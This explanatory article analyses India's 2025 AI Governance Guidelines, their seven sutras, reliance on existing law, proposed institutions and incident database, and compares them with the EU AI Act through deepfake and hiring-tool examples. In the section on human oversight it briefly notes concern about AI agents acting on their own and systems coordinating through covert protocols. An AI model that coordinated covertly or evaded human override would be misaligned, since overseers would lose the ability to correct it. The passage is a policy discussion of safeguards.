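# India's AI Governance Guidelines and their seven principles

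## What are the Guidelines, and what do the seven sutras say?

The India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines) are a policy document on how India should govern artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released them on 5 November 2025 under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for expanding the country's AI computing power, data and skills. They have four parts: seven guiding principles, called sutras; recommendations under six headings, from infrastructure to institutions; an action plan; and practical advice for industry and regulators. The drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing statutes, sector regulators and voluntary measures could deal with many of the risks. By October 2026, however, the government was saying that AI's risks called for a law.

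The Guidelines are not binding. A company that ignores them faces no penalty, though it must still obey the ordinary law, and a regulator is free to take another course. A week after the release, Rahul Matthan (2025), a technology lawyer who sat on the drafting committee, explained in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* that the document contains the committee's recommendations and that the government has to decide what to do about them. In December the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, called the Guidelines "principle-based and not prescriptive", but added that they do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems. The second statement is hard to take literally, because the Guidelines contain no ban and no approval procedure that could stop a deployment. Any restriction has to come from a regulator using its existing powers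 under another law.

### From a permission rule to a set of principles

Before the Guidelines, the Indian government had swung since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening directly, according to the think tank Carnegie India (2024). In April 2023 ministers told Parliament that they were not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that referred to regulating high-risk AI systems.

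In 2023, the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, to work out a regulatory framework specific to India. A subcommittee wrote the Guidelines. It was headed by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, according to USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

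In March 2024, before the subcommittee had published anything, MeitY issued an advisory asking firms to get the government's permission before releasing unreliable AI models in India. It dropped the permission requirement within about two weeks. The Guidelines advise regulators to avoid tools like mandatory approval.

The subcommittee's draft, which came out for public comment in January 2025, did not rule out licensing. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, noted that the subcommittee considered a licensing or authorisation regime for AI companies but judged it better to begin with rules for particular uses of AI. Sridhar also noted that the subcommittee often returned to minimising harm as the core focus of regulation, and thought this closer to the European Union's approach than to the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation" one.

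MeitY first gave the public until 27 January to respond, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*, but the consultation stayed open until 27 February, according to IndiaAI. More than 2,500 submissions arrived from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a new drafting committee to review them, again chaired by Ravindran. Its other members included ministry officials, Matthan, two fellows of the government think tank NITI Aayog, a co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, and a researcher whom the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists under Microsoft Research India. LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) calls the committee's version a "significantly changed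 revision" of the January text.

The most visible change was to the principles, and the new ones came from banking. In August 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, had published the *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), a framework for AI in finance built around seven sutras (Sanskrit for "threads"). Ravindran, Matthan, the MeitY official Abhishek Singh and Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog sat on both that committee and the MeitY committee. In *Free-AI*, Matthan (2025) stressed that the banking framework, unlike most, did not focus only on risk. The MeitY committee kept all seven titles and rewrote the explanations beneath them to fit any sector.

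### The seven sutras

"Trust is the Foundation" is the broadest of the seven sutras. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* call for trust across the AI value chain, which includes developers, deployers and users. This means trust in the technology, in the organisations that build it and in the institutions that supervise it, as well as confidence that individuals will use AI responsibly. It is difficult to derive a specific duty for anyone from this. The MeitY committee justifies the principle on practical grounds, arguing that without trust people will not adopt AI widely enough to deliver its benefits. The Reserve Bank's committee also expected trust to help innovation, but it started from the position that trust is "non-negotiable" in a sector that looks after people's money, a word the MeitY committee left out.

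Under People First, those who design and deploy AI systems should do so in ways that empower individuals, and humans should have final control "as far as possible". As an example of where this qualifier applies, Part 2 of the Guidelines gives high-speed algorithmic trading, where no person can react in time and the committee suggests circuit breakers and automated checks instead. The banking version had no such qualifier and said that humans should have final authority and be able to override the system. It also called for telling citizens when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content, which the rewritten sutra omits.

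The control clause has since loosened again. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary from February 2026, says humans should retain "meaningful control" wherever possible. Final control implies the power to overrule a system, whereas meaningful control could mean much less. The difference doesn't change anyone's legal duties, but a regulator applying the sutra would have two official versions to choose from.

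Innovation over Restraint is mainly an instruction to rule-makers. Governance frameworks should actively encourage the adoption of AI, which the committee regards as a path to economic development and global competitiveness. Innovators should act responsibly and aim for the greatest overall benefit while reducing potential harm. The sutra's last sentence, on priorities, is discussed separately below.

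Under Fairness and Equity, developers should design and test AI systems so that the outcomes are fair and unbiased and do not discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities. Many developers may not yet be able to meet this unqualified requirement, because checking fairness in Indian conditions takes reliable, representative test datasets. The committee acknowledges this need in Part 2 and recommends wider access to such datasets. Its glossary defines fairness as freedom from harmful bias or discrimination, but the committee does not choose between the competing statistical measures of fairness. It changed little from the banking text, replacing the goal of access to financial services for all with inclusive development generally.

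The accountability sutra changed more. The Reserve Bank's committee said that entities deploying AI "remain fully accountable" for outcomes, however autonomous the system is, and cannot shift the blame to the model. Under the Guidelines, both developers and deployers should remain "visible and accountable", with responsibility assigned according to their function, the risk of harm and the due diligence expected of them. The rewritten sutra therefore covers more actors but is less strict about deployers' responsibility.

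The two committees also treated mistakes differently. The Reserve Bank's committee recommended that supervisors be lenient about a first failure if the institution had taken proper precautions, but the same recommendation insisted that the institution still compensate customers for any loss. The MeitY committee, in its discussion of liability, cites the leniency and says that the rule of law is paramount, but does not mention the compensation.

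Understandable by Design contains one of the few uses of "must" in the seven sutras. AI systems must have clear explanations and disclosures, "to the extent technically feasible", so that users and regulators can understand how a system works, what it means for the user and what outcomes its deployer intends. The qualifier weakens the requirement most where people most need an explanation, since the systems that are hardest to explain are the ones that can qualify for the exemption. The committee names nobody to judge feasibility. The banking version required the institutions deploying a system to understand its outcomes. The Guidelines extend the benefit of understanding to users and regulators but no longer state that a deployer should understand its own system.

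Under Safety, Resilience and Sustainability, designers should include safeguards that minimise the risk of harm, and systems should be robust enough to detect anomalies and give early warning. The sutra sets no threshold for when a system is too dangerous to release. It also recommends resource-efficient development and encourages smaller, "lightweight" models. The Reserve Bank's committee had listed the physical, infrastructural and cyber risks that systems should withstand, but the cross-sector version omits that list.

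### What happened to the January principles

The January 2025 draft had eight principles, which Sridhar traced to those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and of Indian industry bodies. *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (Rishikaa and Singh, 2025) summarised each of them. Accountability and fairness reappear among the sutras under nearly the same names. Transparency became Understandable by Design, and the principle on safety, reliability and robustness clearly carries over into the seventh sutra.

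None of the seven sutras mentions privacy, although "privacy and security" was a separate principle in January. Under that principle, AI systems should comply with data protection law and protect users' privacy. The Guidelines do mention privacy later, for instance in the advice to industry on voluntary measures, and data protection law applies regardless of the sutras.

The list also no longer includes "digital by design governance", the idea of using technology to secure compliance with the law. During the consultation, the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, had warned that a digital-first approach could exclude large numbers of people in a country with lower literacy and internet access than the OECD's members. The committee still recommends the idea at some length in Part 2, under the name "techno-legal measures".

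The January draft also paired human-centred values with "do no harm", a phrase that Sood said at the November launch defined the spirit of the framework. But no sutra has that name, and the one that most directly weighs harm against benefit is Innovation over Restraint. The corresponding principle in January was "inclusive and sustainable innovation", meaning that AI should benefit everyone and help meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It described the purpose of innovation but did not rank innovation above anything else.

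### How much does "innovation over restraint" decide?

The third sutra is the only one of the seven that ranks one consideration above another. Its last sentence, taken word for word from the banking report, states that "all other things being equal", responsible innovation should have priority over cautionary restraint.

Read literally, this sutra is a rule for breaking ties. Suppose a regulator is choosing between licensing AI hiring tools and publishing a standard for them. If licensing would prevent more wrongful rejections, other things are not equal and the sutra does not apply. It applies only in the rare cases where the two options are equal on harm, benefit and everything else that matters, and then the regulator should choose the one that leaves developers freer. The adjectives narrow the rule further, because only *responsible* innovation gets preference, and only over *cautionary*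 restraint, which most naturally means restraint imposed before there is evidence. On this reading, even a very strict regulator could accept the sutra without changing anything it does.

Part 4 of the Guidelines advises regulators on using policy instruments to mitigate risk. The committee wants them to give priority to cases of "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being" and to avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as licensing conditions and mandatory approvals, "unless deemed necessary". The available instruments range from industry codes to binding rules, and the committee advises regulators to look for the one that is most useful, most relevant and least burdensome for the purpose.

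All of this advice applies even when other things are not equal. The regulator of hiring tools now starts with a presumption against licensing and needs a reason to depart from it, while a regulator who prefers a voluntary code needs no such reason. A preference that would only have settled ties has become something like a burden of proof on whoever proposes restraint. The order of priorities has a similar effect. Part 2 lists market concentration and loss of control over AI systems among the main risks, but harms that are diffuse or have yet to appear would tend to be addressed after those that people already suffer.

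But a regulator who wanted to act early could also find support in the same sentence, because a *threat* to livelihood or well-being need not have materialised, and well-being is a broad term. The committee also does not say what evidence would show that a licence is necessary, or who decides, though presumably the regulator does.

The sentence also has a different effect in the Guidelines than it had in finance. There it was addressed to a central bank that already supervises the institutions concerned and can penalise them, and the surrounding report told those institutions to adopt board-approved AI policies and compensate customers for losses. A preference for innovation is a modest adjustment to such a system. The Guidelines extend that preference to the whole economy, and it carries greater weight in areas that have no comparable supervisor and little restraint to begin with. The committee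 itself notes that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

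## How are the Guidelines meant to control AI harms without an AI law?

The Guidelines propose regulating what people do with AI rather than the underlying technology. Under this approach, the Reserve Bank oversees AI in banking, the securities regulator oversees trading algorithms, and the police treat fraud committed with AI as fraud. No regulator is responsible for supervising language models as such. The advantage is that sector regulators already know their industries and usually have powers to inspect and penalise the companies in them.

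The plan works only if existing law prohibits most of the harm that AI can do, and the committee argued that it does. An annex matches seven harms to existing statutes. For instance, the Consumer Protection Act covers misleading advertisements about what an AI service can do, and the DPDP Act covers training a model on someone's personal data without consent. The committee rejected a separate AI law only "given the current assessment of risks", and stressed that regulators would have to enforce existing law promptly and consistently. Its action plan lists new laws for emerging risks as a long-term step.

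The details of the annex are less reassuring. For discrimination by AI hiring tools, it lists four statutes, which protect people with disabilities, transgender people, members of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and workers in matters of pay and recruitment. If a tool rejected an applicant because of her accent or home district, she would struggle to bring a claim under any of them. The annex also has no entry for loss of control over AI systems, one of the committee's six main categories of risk, although it is only illustrative.

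The risk assessment is also a problem, because the committee judged existing law to be sufficient before India had the evidence that the committee considered necessary for measuring the risks. The committee says India needs to collect empirical data on the harms AI causes there, and it recommends a national database for this.

### A deepfake under existing law

The committee gives impersonation as one example of a harm that existing law can handle. A fraudster might use a generative AI service to make a fake video of a schoolteacher asking her relatives for money, then post it on a social media platform.

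Existing law covers the fraudster fairly well. Section 66D of the IT Act punishes cheating by personation using a computer. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, also punishes cheating by personation, in section 319(2), and forgery. These offences fit less well if the video humiliates the teacher without deceiving anyone into doing anything. A prosecutor would then have to turn to defamation, under section 356 of the Sanhita, or to the obscenity provisions if the video is sexual. In each case the police must first find the person who made the video. The committee evidently did not think police, cybercrime units and prosecutors were ready to investigate AI-enabled crimes, since it recommends training them to do so.

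The platform is an intermediary because it stores and transmits other people's content. Section 79 of the IT Act gives it immunity for that content as long as it does not initiate the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the material. It must also meet the due diligence duties in the rules for intermediaries, which include removing unlawful content. The teacher can use these duties to get the video taken down even if nobody identifies the fraudster.

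The legal position of the AI service that generated the video is much less certain. The IT Act defines an intermediary as anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record, or who provides a service with respect to that record. The definition is broad enough to include cyber cafes. An AI company could argue that it is also an intermediary because it merely processed the user's photograph and instructions. But the service also created a new video, which is hard to describe as passing on a third party's content.

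Even if the service is an intermediary, it may not keep the immunity. The committee said it "appears" that section 79 would not protect many systems that generate or modify content. Losing immunity would not by itself make the company liable, because section 79 is only a defence. The teacher or a prosecutor would still have to show that the company had broken another law. Cheating requires intent, and a company that offers a general-purpose video tool does not ordinarily intend to defraud anyone.

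Existing law therefore covers the fraudster and the platform, but how it applies to the company best placed to prevent the next such video is unclear. The committee recommended amending the IT Act to settle how the law classifies AI systems, what obligations apply and when liability arises. In February 2026 the government made binding rules on synthetic media (discussed in a later section).

### The gaps that the committee acknowledged

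The committee found the law unclear or incomplete in several areas, including classification and liability. It called for an urgent and comprehensive review of the statutes relevant to AI.

For data protection, the committee relied on the DPDP Act as an existing safeguard, but the Act was not yet in force because the government had not finalised the rules needed to apply it. The government notified those rules later in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with most of the duties. The committee also raised two questions that the rules alone could not settle: how far the Act's exemption for publicly available personal data covers the training of AI models, and whether purpose limitation, the principle that organisations should use data only for the purpose they collected it for, is compatible with models that serve many purposes.

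Current copyright law may prohibit too much. Section 52 of the Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" with a work for private or personal use, including research. The committee read this as excluding commercial use and research by organisations, so it may not cover much of modern AI training. The committee favoured allowing text and data mining (copying works for computational analysis) while protecting copyright holders. It left the details to a separate copyright committee that the government's industry department had set up in April 2025. In a December 2025 working paper, the copyright committee proposed a mandatory licence instead. Developers could train without permission on any work to which they had lawful access, but they would have to pay royalties.

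The most specific gap concerns prenatal sex selection. Indian law bans the use of prenatal tests to find out the sex of a foetus, because some families have used the results to abort girls. An AI model that reads radiology images could also reveal the sex. The committee wanted the government to review the law in light of this risk, but did not say which provisions fell short.

The action plan lists a study of regulatory gaps for the short term and amendments for the medium term, but gives no dates for either. In mid-February 2026, the official summary of MeitY's Guidelines still described a comprehensive review as urgently needed.

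### Voluntary commitments

Beyond existing law, the committee relies first on voluntary measures by companies, such as industry codes, technical standards, self-certification and audits. These should be proportionate to the risk. A low-risk application might need only a transparency report and a way for people to complain, while an AI system used in health or finance might need more safeguards. The committee does not specify those safeguards or provide a framework for classifying risks, though it recommends developing one specific to India.

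The committee proposes several incentives for companies to adopt safeguards. The government could certify, rate or publicly endorse those that do, and give them technical help. Venture capital could go to companies with responsible practices, although the committee does not explain who would direct it. Companies could also join regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials with some legal immunity. In return for the immunity, they would have to publish what they tested, which guardrails they applied and what risks they observed.

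The committee also expects some outside pressure on companies. Regulators and parliamentary committees could question them about their commitments, and competitors and civil society groups could report violations. This pressure should work best on large companies with a reputation to protect. The maker of an obscure face-swapping app, which may be the more likely source of the teacher's deepfake, has little to lose from bad publicity and little reason to want a government certificate.

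Some voluntary measures could later become mandatory, with sector regulators enforcing them. As an intermediate step, the committee said MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance" in the next 9 to 12 months. This period could be for publishing the schedule or for complying with it. Either way, the 12 months ended in early November 2026, and it is unclear whether MeitY ever issued one. The official summary from February acknowledges that voluntary commitments lack legal enforceability and that companies need "meaningful pressure to comply".

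### Graded liability

Graded liability would assign responsibility for harm caused by an AI system using the accountability sutra's criteria of function, risk and due diligence. In the deepfake case, the fraudster would bear the most responsibility. The company that ran the video service would bear the next largest share, and more if it let anyone animate a stranger's photograph without checks. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model might bear little, particularly if it had forbidden such uses and tested for them.

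This ranking is intuitive, but the committee gives no method for reaching it. It does not say how to weigh a minor function against a serious risk, or whether a victim could recover the whole loss from one company and leave that company to pursue the others for their shares. The duties it suggests for companies are mostly procedural: transparency reports, content removal, complaint handling and assistance to the authorities. It also says organisations deploying AI should offer complaint channels in several languages and respond within a reasonable time. A complaint channel may get the teacher's video removed sooner, but it does not get her relatives' money back.

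Graded liability also needs a legal basis, because a court cannot reduce or increase a company's liability based on a policy document. In February 2026, the official summary of MeitY's Guidelines still listed graded liability as a recommendation and said it was not clear enough how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users.

### Techno-legal measures

A techno-legal measure builds a legal requirement into the system, so that breaking the rule becomes difficult or impossible. Under an ordinary privacy rule, a company that uses data without permission faces a penalty afterwards. A techno-legal version would keep the data locked until the system receives proof of permission.

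The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. Someone applying for a loan can allow her bank to share her account records with the lender. Her permission is recorded in a digital "consent token" that specifies what she has agreed to share. The bank's system checks the token before releasing the data, and the token leaves a trail for auditors. "DEPA for AI Training" would adapt this design to the datasets used to train models and combine it with techniques that protect privacy during training.

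The committee acknowledges that privacy-enhancing techniques can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, which could make it less useful, and that DEPA does little once training is over. A model trained entirely on data that people agreed to share can still discriminate against job applicants or produce a deepfake. The committee therefore says that India would also need bias audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific rules for sensitive and high-risk uses.

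For deepfakes, the more relevant techno-legal measure is content authentication, such as a watermark showing that a video came from an AI system. A watermark might have warned the teacher's relatives if their app could read it and the fraudster had not removed it. The committee noted that malicious actors can bypass such safeguards and that tools for tracing content pose privacy risks. It recommended that an expert committee develop global standards, and asked the proposed AI Governance Group to consider whether India also needed further legal measures.

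The data-sharing proposal had moved forward by the end of October 2026. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training at a ministry roundtable, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

### The incident database and human oversight

The committee wanted a national database of AI incidents, so that policymakers could see which harms occur in India and what causes them. Sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and the national system would query them. Companies, public bodies and individuals could submit reports. The findings would inform the country's risk framework and, over time, decisions about regulation.

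Organisations could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties. The reasoning is that a company will not volunteer information about its failures if the report becomes evidence against it. But the committee would only encourage reporting, not require it. A company with a serious failure that nobody else has noticed would still have good reason to keep quiet, so the database could end up with many minor incidents and few of the worst. India already has a stricter rule for cybersecurity incidents, which organisations must report to the national response team, CERT-In, within six hours. That rule covers a hacked AI system, but it would not obviously cover one that wrongly rejects thousands of loan applicants.

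The action plan listed laying the groundwork for the database as a short-term task and operating it as a medium-term one. In February 2026, the official summary of MeitY's Guidelines still listed operating the database as a medium-term task.

To guard against loss of control, the committee says a person should be able to review and override an AI system's output at critical decision points, before it causes harm. Its concerns include AI agents that act on their own and systems that coordinate through covert protocols. The committee also recommends regular testing, monitoring and audit trails, especially in critical sectors.

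These safeguards suit a system that makes decisions one at a time, in a form a person can check. They are harder to apply to an agent that takes thousands of small steps, none of which looks critical on its own. The committee recommends requiring human oversight in sensitive sectors, which would take a sector regulator or a new law.

### The institutions

Because responsibility is spread across many regulators, the committee proposed a small permanent body, the AI Governance Group (AIGG), to coordinate them. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it. The suggested members come from ministries, regulators and government advisory bodies, with no seats for companies or civil society. The group would set overall policy, study gaps in the law and issue guidelines on accountability, while sector regulators would continue to enforce the rules. The committee did not suggest giving the group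 power to fine a company or overrule a regulator.

A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks and developments abroad. MeitY's committee wanted the AI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up under the IndiaAI Mission, to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. MeitY's committee did not propose giving the institute the power to compel developers to submit models for testing. In February 2026, the official list of recommendations still included adequate resources for the institute.

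By late April 2026, the government had formed a coordinating body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), which appears to be the committee's AIGG with an added economic role. Officials expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and to plan retraining for workers whose jobs AI might displace, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. A separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee, with members from industry and the Indian Institutes of Technology, would advise it.

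The same officials, whom Aryan does not name, also expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. This was less than six months after the committee had advised against a separate law. Such a framework would also change the basis of regulation, because it would cover companies for the technology they make, whatever sector their customers work in.

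### The telecom regulator's draft

The clearest example of the sector-based approach is the draft guidelines on the use of AI in telecom networks and services that the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published on 30 October 2026. They are meant to implement the national Guidelines in the telecom sector, according to the official statement reported in IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). The statement dates the national document to February 2026, when the government presented it at the AI Impact Summit, although MeitY had first released it earlier.

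TRAI's draft probably adopts the seven sutras. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) describes the draft as based on a set of seven, presumably the sutras, and the official statement lists most of the sutras' themes when it introduces the national Guidelines.

The proposed duties are much more concrete than the sutras. Each operator would need a board-approved AI policy and a committee, headed by a senior executive, to review its AI systems at least once every financial year. It would also have to classify every system as high, medium or low risk. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) suggests that a system that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area, while a chatbot that answers routine customer questions might fall into a lower category. Before deploying a system, the operator would check that it works reliably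 and produces fair results. Its employees would then monitor the system and step in when it makes a mistake.

The draft is stricter than the national Guidelines on two points. Operators would have to report critical and high-severity AI incidents to TRAI and keep central databases of incidents and complaints, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. They would also be accountable for the results of any AI system they use, including one bought from another company. This is closer to the Reserve Bank committee's rule that deployers remain fully accountable than to graded liability. Customers would have one company to hold responsible, and the operator would have to recover its losses from the supplier, if its contract allows.

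TRAI's draft did not yet define the severity levels or set deadlines for reporting, and both would affect how many incidents TRAI hears about. The proposals were not binding when TRAI published them, and the consultation was due to close on 27 November 2026. They would apply only to companies with a telecom licence or authorisation. The service that made the schoolteacher's deepfake would need neither, so even a strict final version would not cover it.

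## How does India's approach differ from the EU AI Act?

The main difference is when the law intervenes. Under the Guidelines, a company can usually release an AI system without showing anyone that it is safe, and is held responsible afterwards if the system breaks an existing law. The EU AI Act, a regulation that took effect in August 2024 and is binding in every member state, requires companies to prepare and check certain sensitive systems before releasing them. But the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the difference is smaller in practice.

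### What the EU Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices at the top, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Below them are high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan. A third group has only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make clear that users are talking to a machine, and anyone publishing a deepfake must label it. All other systems face no requirements. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that put their share at 85%.

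The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the same month that MeitY released the Guidelines, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act and delaying these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put the delay into law in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

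Much of the rest already applies. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026, when enforcement also began. But national enforcement can start only once a member state has set up its authorities, according to the Data Protection Report (2026).

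The EU AI Act's newest ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers tools intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The maker of a face-swapping app could therefore break EU law without intending any harm. When the committee wrote India's Guidelines, such a company's legal position in India was unclear. The EU ban would not cover a fake video of a schoolteacher asking her relatives for money. The Act requires only that such a video be marked and labelled, and a fraudster is unlikely to add the label.

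### The two approaches compared

| | India's Guidelines (November 2025) | EU AI Act (as amended in July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None of their own; existing laws apply | Binding |
| What triggers a duty | Conduct that an existing law or sector rule covers | The use of a system, or the type of model |
| Timing | Mostly after harm, unless a sector rule applies earlier | Before release and during use for high-risk systems |
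| Enforcement | Sector regulators, police and courts | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office |
| Penalties | Those in existing laws | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | No separate duties | Separate duties for developers |
| The state's own use | Training and encouragement | Some bans, registration and other duties |

The EU AI Act's highest fines are for banned practices. Most other breaches carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). *Chapter XII* of the Act sets the limit for companies at whichever amount is higher. In India, the penalty depends on which older statute applies, so two companies that cause similar harm with AI could face very different consequences.

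The effect of India's decision to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself is clearest with general-purpose models. In the EU, developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Guidelines discuss such models mainly as something India should build. MeitY's committee described government support for four start-ups developing them, including funding for up to 25% of their computing costs. If a model were good at writing malicious software, Indian police could pursue the people who used it for that purpose, but no regulator supervises the model itself.

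The Guidelines also place few limits on the state. The committee recommended training officials to buy and use AI responsibly, and it wanted the AI Governance Group to oversee national initiatives in the public and private sectors. Its survey of foreign frameworks included New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, which sets commitments for government algorithms, but the committee did not propose an Indian equivalent. A citizen would have to challenge the state under the Constitution or another existing law.

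The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and bars public authorities from using high-risk systems that are not in the EU database. But it exempts military and national security uses, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make high-risk systems comply if they were in use before the new start dates.

### A hiring tool in both systems

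Suppose an employer uses software to sort CVs. The software marks down applicants with long employment gaps, and it rejects a qualified woman whose gap was due to treatment for a spinal injury that left her disabled.

In India, the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016, is the statute in the Guidelines' annex that fits her case. Its definition of discrimination includes exclusions based on disability that have the "purpose or effect" of denying someone equal rights, so she would not have to prove that the employer meant to exclude disabled people. She would still have to connect the rejection to her disability, and the employer could reply that the filter was a proportionate way of finding people with recent experience.

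Her position also depends on who the employer is. Section 20 of the disability act, which specifically bans discrimination in employment, covers government establishments. Against a private company, she would have to rely on the general ban in section 3.

She could complain to her state's commissioner for persons with disabilities, or to the Chief Commissioner if the matter falls under the central government. A commissioner can demand documents, which might show how the software scored her, but can only recommend a remedy. A court could fine the employer for breaking the act, but only up to 10,000 rupees (roughly €100) for a first offence.

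All this assumes that she suspects the software. The Guidelines do not oblige the employer to tell her that a machine sorted her CV, and the vendor would not have had to test the tool for bias. India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has issued a standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems, but it is voluntary. The committee's illustrative list of the bodies responsible for AI in their sectors leaves out the labour ministry, so it is hard to say which regulator would look for faulty hiring tools before anyone complained.

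Under the EU's high-risk rules, the vendor would have to do much of the work before the tool received any CVs. It would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, make the system keep logs, design it for human oversight and register it. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself take the tool out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, which summarised the Commission's draft guidelines.

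To test whether the tool disadvantages disabled people, the vendor would need to know which applicants are disabled. The amended Act lets companies process such sensitive data to detect bias where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A good test might reveal the tool's penalty for career gaps. But the vendor assesses a CV filter itself, without outside approval, so a careless vendor could miss the problem and still declare that the tool complies.

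The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the employer its own duties. The employer would have to assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants it is using a high-risk system. If the employer had reason to think the tool posed a risk, it would have to stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities.

The rejected applicant could also ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. EU data protection law provides it for some automated decisions, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc pointed out.

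An explanation would not get her the job or any money. The AI Act does not give her a right to compensation, so she would have to sue under national discrimination law, much as she would in India. But an EU directive from 2000 gives her an advantage. It requires member states to ban disability discrimination by private as well as public employers, and once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

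This older law would help her most in December 2026, because the vendor's and employer's duties do not start until December 2027. The right to an explanation is probably unavailable too, since it depends on the high-risk classification, which also starts then. Even after that, the new duties may not cover the tool that rejected her. A system already on the market by that date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to release hiring tools early and avoid significant changes to them.

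### The case for the EU's choice, and its costs

The Commission argues that existing law is not enough because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, for example in hiring. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, similarly argues that people cannot challenge an algorithm's decision if they cannot see how the algorithm reached it. The Indian half of the hiring example supports this argument, because the applicant has a law to rely on but the employer and the vendor hold the evidence she needs.

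The EU also had a reason to legislate that India does not share. Without an EU-wide law, member states could have passed conflicting laws and divided the single market. India's Parliament can legislate for the whole country whenever it chooses, so waiting carries less risk of this.

The drawbacks of the EU's choice became clear before the high-risk duties had started. In the 2026 amending regulation, the EU acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected", partly because national authorities and the technical standards that tell companies in detail how to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard was out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated.

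Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. In her view, the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only delay those requirements. The delay does not make the eventual duties much lighter. But late standards are a reason to prepare better before a law takes effect, and they don't show that its requirements are wrong. Nobody can yet show that the high-risk duties prevent harm either, because no company has had to comply with them.

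The amendments also brought the EU slightly closer to India's approach. They moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the sector's own safety law and let the Commission limit duties that overlap with equally protective rules for other products. But the EU still requires the sector rules to match the Act's level of protection.

### Do the reasons for India's choice hold up?

In November 2025, MeitY's committee described the primary goal "at this stage" as using AI for growth, inclusion and competitiveness, and it expected wide adoption to raise productivity and create jobs. That is a good reason to avoid burdening ordinary uses of AI, most of which the EU Act also leaves alone. The two approaches conflict over sensitive uses like health, education and credit, where India hopes for some of the largest benefits and where mistakes can do the most damage. Because the committee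 also held that adoption depends on trust, it needed evidence that binding safeguards in these areas would discourage more adoption than they encouraged, but it offered none.

The argument from limited regulatory capacity is stronger. The committee noted that Indian officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or oversee their use. If the EU struggled to set up its authorities and standards on time, India would probably struggle more. However, relying on existing law also takes capacity, because many bodies, such as the banking regulator, the telecom regulator and a state disability commissioner, would each have to understand AI well enough to enforce their own rules. Duties on vendors would at least make companies produce some of the evidence those officials need.

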